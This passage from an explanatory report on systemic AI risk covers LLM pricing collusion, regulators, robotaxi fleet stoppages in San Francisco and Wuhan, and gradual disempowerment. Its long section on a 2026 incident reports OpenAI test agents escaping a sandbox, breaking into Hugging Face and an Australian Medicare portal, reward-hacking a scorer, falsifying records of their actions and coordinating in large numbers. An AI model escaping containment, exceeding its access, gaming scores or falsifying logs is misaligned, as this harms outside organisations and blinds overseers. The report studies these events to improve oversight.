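*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested this with agents based on GPT-4, each setting prices for one of two competing firms in a simulated market. In every round, the agents received the history of prices and sales and could leave notes for themselves. The researchers asked them to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion, but prices settled above the competitive level. When the instructions included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more, the agents charged less, though still more than the competitive price. The agents without the reminder wrote more often in their notes about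 avoiding a price war.

That small change of wording matters for regulators because a company could raise its customers' prices through an instruction that looks harmless. The experiment does not show how common the problem is, because its market was simple, its customers were simulated, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) cites a related simulation by Paudel and Das, in which learning programs set prices for charging electric cars. The simulation produced moderate collusion, with scores between 0.14 and 0.45 on an index that Paudel and Das devised.

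Darius and colleagues also cite the American case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The plaintiffs allege that competing landlords supplied confidential data to one program, which then helped to align their rents. Competition authorities can look for such a shared supplier, but they would find it harder to prove a case against separate agents that had each learned to avoid undercutting the other. A circuit breaker would not help, because a price that stays too high does not trigger one.

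### Financial authorities on AI in 2025 and 2026

In *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar models might take similar positions and make a shock worse. It also said that a trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act in ways that make stress more likely. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together authorities from the largest economies, reported in October 2025 that most of these authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how financial firms use AI. Neither body claimed that AI had already caused a crash.

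The House of Commons Treasury Committee was more critical. In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026), it accused the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, of waiting to see what would happen. It called on the Bank and the FCA to run stress tests designed for AI. An ordinary stress test checks whether a bank would survive a bad scenario, such as a deep recession. A test for AI could measure how trading and lending systems would respond to a sudden market shock.

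The Flash Crash suggests that such a test should run the systems of several firms together. Waddell & Reed's program sold as the firm had specified, and the high-frequency traders' programs behaved much as they had all week, so each could have passed a test on its own. A joint test would be harder to arrange, because firms keep their trading systems secret and their models may change between tests.

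It may also be unclear who should answer for a failure. The FCA's Mills Review of 2026, which Reed and colleagues quote, warns that a regulator may be unable to identify who is actually responsible for a decision made through AI. Reed and colleagues trace part of the problem to the supply chain. A model's developer knows its weaknesses but not how a bank will use it, and the bank may not know those weaknesses. Some risks appear only when components from different suppliers work together. Reed and colleagues would keep the bank primarily responsible but give suppliers duties that match what each knows and controls.

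After the Flash Crash, investigators could trace every E-mini trade to an account, but they still needed almost five months to publish an explanation. With AI agents, tracing a trade to an account would identify the owner but might not explain the trade. Reed and colleagues note that an agent can give a plausible explanation of its reasoning that may not reflect how it reached the decision.

### A projection for the electricity grid

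Darius and colleagues imagine a similar chain of reactions in a future electricity grid. In their scenario, AI agents trade power for single homes and for "virtual power plants", which pool the solar panels and batteries of many homes. Other agents help to balance the national network and trade across borders. People in control centres still run the network with the help of software, so the scenario is a projection and offers no evidence of how such agents would behave.

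In the scenario, a favourable forecast for renewable energy leads several trading agents to buy electricity. The price rises a little, and agents that follow trends buy as well. Trade publications report the rise, which attracts more buyers, until the price no longer reflects the cost of generating power. A power-station failure or profit-taking then causes the price to fall suddenly. Some agents might trade against the trend and dampen it, while others might make small purchases to fake a trend and exploit the agents that follow.

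The first step is doubtful, because a forecast of plentiful wind or sunshine should normally make electricity cheaper, and the scenario gives no reason why competent agents would buy in response. Darius and colleagues acknowledge that mature agents would not follow prices blindly for ever, but argue that even a short period of imitation could do damage. The study they cite on herding in energy markets concerns oil prices during crises, so it is weak evidence about AI agents trading household electricity.

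Errors in electricity trading could do physical harm. An operator could suspend trading, as the Chicago exchange suspended the E-mini, but power would keep flowing and supply would still have to match demand from second to second. If a false price had led thousands of home batteries to start charging, the network operator would have to find the extra electricity or disconnect some customers while the market was closed.

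## Driverless taxis in a power cut: San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, and driverless taxis run by Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, stopped in the streets. Their software could take them through junctions with dead lights, but many stopped to wait for an answer from the company's remote staff, who had too many requests to handle. A car that stops in a junction blocks the traffic behind it, whereas an exchange can halt trading for a few seconds and harm hardly anyone.

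### What happened on 20 December

The first traffic lights failed around noon. In the early afternoon, firefighters went to a fire at a substation owned by the power company PG&E. The outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Police directed traffic by hand, and the city advised residents to stay at home.

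Waymo gave its first account three days later in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The company said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but some had waited so long for remote staff that they added to the congestion. It did not say how many cars had stopped. When the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, asked for the number at a conference in January, Waymo's representative declined to give it, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026).

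Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) reported in a written response to the commission that 829 of its cars had spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. It counted 1,593 stoppages, which the commission defines as stops of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, at most 64 cars, some of which had already parked out of the way.

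These figures do not show how badly the cars blocked traffic. Waymo pointed out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates the problem at dark junctions. But the total also counts a 40-minute stop the same as a two-minute one.

Requests for help rose far above their usual level at about 5 p.m. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 and directed cars to park or return to their depots. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still off.

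### Ambulances, fire crews and buses

SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account, on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments as well as the transport agency. It identifies 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, a step that stops new trips but does not move cars that are already stuck.

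Fire department records describe three cases:

- At the burning substation, a Waymo car blocked the road, and firefighters had to move it before more crews could get through.
- An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late.
- A car blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building near Chinatown. Ten minutes after calling Waymo's emergency hotline, a dispatcher was still on hold.

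The city did not report whether the ambulance's delay harmed the patient. Stopped cars also blocked seven public transport vehicles, one of them for 41 minutes.

Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times that afternoon and evening and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Meanwhile, emergency calls were about 40% above average. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually texted Waymo's chief executive the locations of blocked streets. His messages appear in a San Francisco Chronicle story, which Mass Transit republished as *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026). The hotline had also failed during an emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers called five times without an effective response and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

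The city conceded that its records could not separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut. Most of the additional emergency calls were unrelated to driverless cars, and human drivers were stuck in the same traffic. But the city expected its count to be too low, because staff put responding to an emergency before paperwork.

### Why the remote staff fell behind

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where cars take turns. Sometimes it also requests confirmation from a remote worker, and the car waits for the reply before proceeding. The company introduced this check as a precaution when it had few cars, and the check had worked in smaller outages.

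An example with invented numbers shows how such a check can fail. Suppose 20 remote workers serve 800 cars and take a minute to answer each request, so together they can handle 20 requests a minute. On an ordinary day each car sends a request once every two hours, so the workers receive fewer than seven a minute and answer them immediately.

Then the traffic lights fail, and each moving car needs an answer every 20 minutes. At first the fleet sends 40 requests a minute, twice as many as the staff can handle. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue stops growing once 400 cars are standing still. The 400 still moving then send 20 requests a minute, which the staff can keep up with. Each request now takes 20 minutes to resolve, including the one minute the staff spend answering it.

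Suppose there are *N* cars, each drives for *T* minutes between requests, and the staff can answer *a* requests per minute. If the staff cannot keep up, about *N* − *aT* cars end up standing still, and each waits *N*/*a* − *T* minutes for an answer.

| A moving car asks for help every | Requests per minute at first | Cars standing still | Wait for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 7 | 7 | 1 minute |
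| 60 minutes | 13 | 13 | 1 minute |
| 30 minutes | 27 | 200 | 10 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 40 | 400 | 20 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 80 | 600 | 30 minutes |

In this example, requests can double from the ordinary level without causing any delay, but if they double again, the wait rises to ten minutes. A manager who looked only at ordinary days would see staff idle two-thirds of the time and might conclude that the company had more than enough of them. The queue also forms quickly. If each car makes a request every 20 minutes, about 250 cars would be standing still after 20 minutes and about 375 after 55 minutes, roughly the time Waymo took to suspend its service after requests surged.

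Real queues can be worse, because a stopped car blocks others. According to an essay published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, someone has to free the cars in the right order, which is difficult if remote staff deal with each car separately.

The power cut also affected several parts of the system at once, as is typical of systemic risk. It knocked out the lights, disrupted public transport and hit Waymo's own facilities, so the company started recalling some cars at about 3 p.m., before the surge in requests.

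### A similar stoppage in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on roads across Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said that 100 or more had stopped, and the police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, 2026). Nobody was injured, although videos appeared to show that other vehicles had hit some of the stopped cars (Wang, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, 2026).

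A Chinese technology column, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), gives a more specific cause. The cars lost contact with Baidu's servers, which triggered a safety routine that stopped them where they were. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours, and neither the emergency button nor the phone in the car brought effective help. The column is not an official investigation, and Baidu had not commented on the cause when the first reports appeared.

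If the column is right, the cars in San Francisco could still reach the remote staff, but the staff could not keep up, while in Wuhan the connection failed. The result was similar because in both cities a car that got no answer stayed in the road. Stopping is often the safest choice for a single car that needs help, but a hundred cars stopping at once can close major roads.

China reacted more strongly than California. It suspended new licences for driverless vehicles, and Baidu's service in Wuhan stopped during the investigation, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. In July, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported that authorisations were in force again. A draft mandatory national standard, completed in June, would require the car to find a reasonable course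 of action on its own when communication is unstable or remote help fails.

### What Waymo and California changed in 2026

Waymo made two changes to deal with power cuts. A sudden rise in requests about dead traffic lights now triggers an internal alert, so the company can react sooner. Staff can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more information and reduces the number of requests. In the invented example, halving the requests would remove the queue as effectively as doubling the staff. But staff would then check less often whether it is safe to cross, so the software has to be right more often.

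The company told the commission that the outage raised no safety issue that needed new rules. The city disagreed and asked the state to require emergency plans scaled to the size of a company's fleet, joint exercises with local agencies, and data on where cars stop and for how long. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) quotes two engineers who also wanted more regulation. Missy Cummings of George Mason University called for backup remote operations in case of a catastrophic failure, and Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University wanted companies to prove they could handle an earthquake.

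California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, adopted new rules in April (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Local officials can declare an area closed to driverless cars, and companies must then order their cars out within two minutes. The rules also set standards for remote staff, require reports of immobilised vehicles and allow the DMV to limit the size of a fleet. Calls to the emergency services hotline also queued in December, so to meet the 30-second limit in the next large emergency, a company will need enough people to answer many calls at once.

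The provisions on emergency response took effect on 1 July (Digital Policy Alert, *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*, 2026). Three days later, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after the Independence Day fireworks in San Francisco. Some ran out of power and had to be towed (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). In a letter to the state, the mayor cited reports that the manual override for emergency crews had not worked as designed.

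This time a crowd of more than 100,000 people caused the problem, so a fix for dead traffic lights would not have helped. The city's public transport also failed that night, and its operator apologised. Some residents want robotaxis off the streets during big events. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor quoted in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), replied that this could work only in the short term, because janitors still have to get home at night and hospital technicians still have to get to work. His objection will become stronger as more people depend on the service.

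### Can fewer crashes go with larger failures?

Driverless cars may also prevent many injuries. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026), a summary of a CNN investigation, notes that, according to Waymo's data, its cars are much less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries. The investigation described new problems for emergency crews and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, but that crashes per million miles are falling. The falling rate shows that the cars are improving, but it doesn't compare them with human drivers on the same roads.

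A fleet with a low crash rate can still have rare, large failures, because the two have different causes. Human drivers make most of their mistakes separately, but cars with the same software can repeat the same mistake, much as trading programs built on the same model can all sell on the same day. In autumn 2026, three Waymo cars drove into the same closed construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco. After this and another incident, the DMV banned the company from all California freeways on 11 November, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June over similar errors. Shared software also has an advantage, since a successful correction can reach every car, whereas human drivers have to learn one at a time, but the November incidents happened after such software corrections.

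The benefit could easily outweigh the risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that human drivers would cause 100 serious injuries a year over the distance a fleet covers, and the fleet causes 20. Over ten years, the fleet would prevent 800 serious injuries. A citywide failure once a decade would have to cause more than 800 to outweigh that benefit, and San Francisco's account of December describes nothing near that scale.

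But there is much more evidence about how the cars perform in ordinary traffic than in emergencies. By December 2025 Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver, but those miles included only a few citywide emergencies and no major earthquake. Crash rates also don't count ambulances that arrive 40 minutes late. Crash statistics are therefore a reason to welcome the cars on ordinary days, but they cannot show how a fleet several times larger would behave in a disaster.

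### Limits on autonomy in critical infrastructure

Research on critical infrastructure, the systems a society needs to function, treats such surprises as normal. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue that AI copes with variation resembling its training data but struggles when failures spread from one system to another. Stress and too much information also impair people's judgement in a crisis. Sharma and Pursiainen therefore propose "bounded autonomy", in which the degree of human control depends on the task, the time available and the consequences of a mistake.

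They distinguish four arrangements: a human out of the loop (as when software balances an electricity grid in milliseconds), a human on the loop, a human in the loop, and what they call human-in-command, in which people set goals and limits for the whole system and the software acts within them. For transport, they recommend a human on the loop in routine operation, and either human approval of individual actions or human-in-command in emergencies.

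The San Francisco power cut is evidence against individual approval in an emergency that affects a whole fleet, because the emergency multiplies the number of approvals needed. Human-in-command fits better because one official can close an area to every car, and one employee can mark a region as blacked out, however many cars there are. Sharma and Pursiainen developed their scheme from standards, law and earlier research, and did not test it on a real fleet. They warn that a constant stream of alerts can overload the people in charge.

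Human-in-command still depends on a working connection. A major earthquake could cut the power and the mobile network together, and then neither an employee's answer nor an official's order would reach the cars. The cars would have to rely on the software already on board, a situation that the Chinese draft standard covers. San Francisco has asked for exercises on real roads, where a company could disconnect some of its cars and see whether they clear the way for a fire engine.

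## AI agents that entered outside systems: the Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to. The agents carried on when they could not solve their tasks, whereas many of San Francisco's taxis had stopped when they needed a person's answer. Hundreds of the agents worked together.

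### The attack on Hugging Face

The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent has to use a known weakness in a practice program to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI runs such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this test ran with fewer safeguards than the company uses in its public products. The agents were supposed to stay on isolated virtual computers.

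Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident.

OpenAI also intended each agent to work alone. On 8 July one of them left a request for help in an internal system that other agents could read, and others responded. The fullest account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote with a researcher from Redwood Research. They counted roughly 1,200 participating agents and more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July, an average of nearly ten a minute. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part.

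About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on Saturday, 11 July. They ran their own commands on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. In the wider effort to cheat on the test, one agent assigned hundreds of tasks, and the recipients often passed parts of them to other agents. Agents in the simulated influence campaign had coordinated just as readily.

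Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack, but the company did not know whose agents they were. It found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets, and it informed law enforcement.

On 19 July, eight days after the attack began, OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity inside the company's own network. OpenAI linked the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and announced the link the next day. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked for some credentials to be cancelled and learned they already had been.

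### What the agents were after

OpenAI's first explanation was that the agents wanted secret information they could use to cheat. METR found, more specifically, that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours, agents had found a general way to work out the hidden data for any task, so they already had their answers. But they had read a published paper about the test and wrongly concluded that the scorer would reject an answer obtained by cheating.

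OpenAI had not included that check in its version of the test. Some agents had the right answer days before they stopped, and nothing they did afterwards could have raised their scores.

OpenAI calls this behaviour reward hacking, which means completing a task in an unintended way that still earns the reward. Its researchers reviewed one of the training runs behind the model mainly responsible and found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools. The training reinforced both behaviours. OpenAI concludes only that this may have contributed to the attack.

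METR inferred the agents' aims from the text the agents generated while working. Such text can mislead, but here it matched what the agents did over several days. Some agents wrote that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised and then continued, while at least one declined to take part.

Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. More than 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained false entries, though all of these were small tests. An analyst quoted in ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* said the agents had sought to deceive human monitors. But *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people and mostly tried to fool the scorer. A false record still misleads any supervisor who reads it, whatever the agent's aim.

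### A hacking test at the edge of "not weaponised"

The incident is a borderline case for a study of peacetime risk. To measure its agents' skill at attacking, OpenAI had told them to attack practice software and had reduced the safeguards that would normally make them refuse. To Hugging Face, the event looked like any other serious attack, and the company had to respond before it knew whether anyone meant it harm.

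Nobody used the agents to attack Hugging Face. The closest comparison is accidental damage from a shell that lands outside a firing range. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's technical review, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In the classification by Saeri and colleagues, the case belongs under dangerous capabilities rather than weapons and cyberattacks.

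Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objects to describing the agents as acting on their own. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he says in WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). He is right that OpenAI remains responsible, and Surber would have agreed. His claim that the system followed specific instructions is harder to reconcile with the later reports. The instructions concerned a practice program, and some agents recognised in writing that Hugging Face was not part of the task.

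Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. ABC News reports that in those cases the companies had given the models internet access, either on purpose or by mistake, and that all the companies had removed safeguards for testing.

### Australia's Medicare portal

A less publicised intrusion in June fits the definition of peacetime risk better, because the agent's task did not involve hacking. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, the agent broke into Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

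OpenAI found the case only when it reviewed old tests after the Hugging Face attack. The Australian government later released almost 100 pages of emails and messages about its own response, from which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs most of this timeline:

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
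| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Albanese tells the public | 97 |

The email went to an address where the public can report security problems. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information. Services Australia rated the impact as low, which helps explain why the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

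On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, and had since learned that it was better to give partial information early. He also agreed that the intrusion might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and reported a later case to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours.

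The government is considering a law that would require companies to report such incidents, and Kwon said OpenAI would welcome one. If the law had given OpenAI 72 hours from the day it recorded the incident, Services Australia would have received notice by 15 August instead of 10 September, which is still eight weeks after the intrusion. A duty to report applies only once the developer notices an incident, so most of the delay would have remained unless the law also required monitoring.

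### Oversight that depended on the developer

OpenAI had several chances to stop the July attack. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, during training, and later that month an internal team noticed the messages and forbidden internet access. On 4 July, heavy agent activity caused an outage. The security team closed some of the routes the agents had used and rebuilt the affected system, which happened to delete the messages. But the people leading the response did not know how significant the messages were, and OpenAI resumed the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

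OpenAI also had better monitoring than it used. OpenAI (2026) states that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. The test's design therefore left people unable to oversee the agent, since no one could have read ten messages a minute and the company had not turned on the software that might have alerted them. Companies have a reason to remove safeguards when they measure what a model can do, because they learn little about the abilities of a model that refuses every task. But monitoring need not make a model refuse, and a test could let the agent attack its practice target while still raising an alarm if it contacts anything else.

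The incident mainly harmed organisations other than OpenAI, which reported no effect on its products or its customers' data. Hugging Face's staff had to trace the intrusion, rebuild machines and replace credentials. They first asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. The staff then used an openly available Chinese model on Hugging Face's own computers. In Australia, security staff worked overnight to check the weakness, and the public lost access to the statistics portal.

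Independent investigators also depended on OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company restricted METR and Redwood to a short period in July. The two organizations did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the quality of the safeguards or OpenAI's planned repairs. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their report.

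METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about US$400,000. It stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes. It also admitted that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of the report's wording. METR stands by its findings, and OpenAI gave it more than a thousand uncensored transcripts, but METR is not fully independent because it needs OpenAI's goodwill for future investigations.

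One reader, commenting on a LessWrong copy of the report *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, wanted outside investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the US agency that investigates air crashes. The reader suggested that if companies refused, the law should compel them after sufficiently severe incidents. METR itself has called for independent investigations into root causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would examine whether particular training runs had produced the behaviour and whether the company's repairs would address it.

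### Pauses in training and official inquiries

After the July attack, OpenAI locked away the internal model mainly responsible and delayed training runs for its most advanced models. In September it again stopped training its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

OpenAI announced the second pause on 25 September, a few hours after disclosing that agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes two of these cases. In one, agents found access keys for Department of Education data but collected only public information. In the other, they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being asked.

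The September pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During it, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its test environments. In some cases they succeeded by finding previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI repaired before it resumed training on 1 October. It also barred the models in training from the internet.

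Outsiders cannot yet tell how well the repairs work. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported weaknesses they had found earlier in the year, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its products, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI expects to pause training again as new problems appear.

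Australia has reacted more firmly than the United States. Besides the committee that questioned Kwon, a Senate inquiry called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026). The government set up a task force, began examining whether the Medicare intrusion broke Australian law, and released its correspondence on 23 November. It plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. President Trump agreed with China's President Xi to share information about AI dangers, but said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

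### Possible harm and probable harm

Commentators have drawn different lessons from a year of such events. In a 2026 editorial in Science, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL argued that people understand AI less and less, while AI systems are getting better at modeling people. This is partly because AI systems now design and refine other AI systems, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*.

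The Hugging Face investigation supports part of this argument. METR had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and left much of the analysis to AI agents that it described as often unreliable. If investigators come to rely on such analysis, they may lose practice in reading the originals, just as doctors who rely on AI might lose practice in searching for growths.

The incident is weak evidence that these agents were beyond human understanding. They wrote out their reasoning in largely readable English, and three outsiders reconstructed the agents' main aims within weeks. An OpenAI team had noticed the first signs in May, but the warning did not reach the people who needed it. That can happen even with a system as simple as Australia's Robodebt.

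Sceptics object that people are mistaking a possible catastrophe for a probable one. In *AI could possibly end humanity* (Broad and Metz, 2026), the computer scientist Oren Etzioni says "we are very far away" from an AI that escapes and kills millions, and that he worries far more about an escaped virus. The risk analyst James Hammitt adds that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones. Broad and Metz also point out that companies can still shut down agents that misbehave.

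The objection is convincing against the view that July's attack proves a disaster is coming. The agents were trying to pass a test under reduced safeguards, and OpenAI stopped the test runs once it understood what was happening. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last. The milder escape in September counts against its being the last, since it gave OpenAI another warning without a disaster.

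The objection is much weaker against the more modest claim that agents will enter other people's systems without being instructed to. They have already done so, and OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. The company's review covered billions of test and training runs, and at that scale even extremely rare behaviour may cause regular harm. If an agent enters an outside system in one run out of every ten million, two billion runs will produce 200 intrusions.

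Even that calculation assumes that runs fail independently, but 700 agents joined a single attack in July. To estimate the risk, investigators would need to know how often agents leave their assigned task, how often they draw others in, and how much the safeguards reduce both. The developers own the records that could provide this information.

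## The argument that people lose influence step by step: gradual disempowerment

OpenAI could stop its runaway agents once staff understood what was happening. With gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence to AI, there might never be a point at which people recognise the problem and can stop it. They would hand over one task after another, usually for a sensible reason, and only the combined effect would be harmful.

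The best-known version of the argument is in a conference paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. It concerns a future in which AI does almost all work better or more cheaply than people. Nobody can observe that future yet, so the argument depends mainly on whether each step follows from the one before.

### The steps of the argument

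The argument starts from the claim that large institutions serve people fairly well. *Gradual disempowerment*, a summary by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, concedes that these institutions also wage wars and pollute. But on the whole, humanity has become more numerous, richer and longer-lived.

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why institutions look after people. People can control institutions directly, such as by voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to function, so a factory that mistreats its workers may lose them, and a government that ruins its farmers loses their taxes. If AI could replace people in these roles, institutions would have less reason to look after them.

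| What people supply | Why it gives them influence | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Work | They can strike or leave | AI agents and robots |
| Spending | Companies must make what they want | Purchases by other AI-run companies |
| Taxes | Governments need them to earn money | Taxes on the profits of AI |
| Service as soldiers and officials | They can refuse an order | Autonomous weapons and software |
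| Ideas and art | Culture spreads through human minds | Content and companions made by AI |

In a later post, *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit attributes most of the institutions' good behaviour to their need for people. But rich countries spend heavily on retired people, who do little paid work, and on people with severe disabilities, who may never have done any. Votes, family ties and moral conviction evidently matter too. However, pensioners and disabled people live among workers who care about them and expect to grow old themselves, so their treatment does not show how a state would behave if it needed hardly anyone.

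Competition makes it costly to keep people in their roles. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* imagines a manufacturer, Hammer Co., that can replace its factory workers with robots and its office staff with AI agents. Suppose a hammer costs US$10 to make with people and US$6 without them. If a rival automates and sells at US$8, Hammer Co. must automate too or lose US$2 on every hammer it sells at that price. An owner who cares about her staff can delay automating only until her savings run out.

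The same pressure can affect the owner herself. *The Silent Consensus*, a 2026 Harvard lecture by an OpenAI employee speaking for himself, describes a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and invest money better than people can. If human involvement only slows such a company down, its managers and owners have a strong incentive to stop intervening. Governments may face similar pressure if they fear a rival state will automate its economy or army first.

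A loss of influence in one area can then cause losses in others. Companies that earn most of a country's income can lobby for laws that suit them and pay for media that make those laws popular. The new laws may in turn speed up automation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this mutual reinforcement could make the loss of human influence effectively irreversible.

Culture could also escape human control, though this may seem less likely than with the economy or the state, since people create culture. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic's notes on the paper, praises its point about culture. In the past, a way of life that left people unable to support themselves tended to disappear along with its followers. If machines did the work, beliefs and habits that harm people could spread without that check.

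*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and argues that the spiral begins in culture, because that is where people form the values they later use to govern the economy and the state. As evidence, it claims that recommendation algorithms have already changed election results, but it cites only one work, from 2014, to support this. The evidence on AI and elections remains disputed, and the spiral could equally begin with jobs.

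### Why no AI has to turn hostile

Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked. In the more familiar takeover scenario, a system has goals its makers did not intend, hides them and seizes power when it is strong enough. Engineers could prevent that kind of takeover, at least in principle, by finding the hidden goals or building systems without them.

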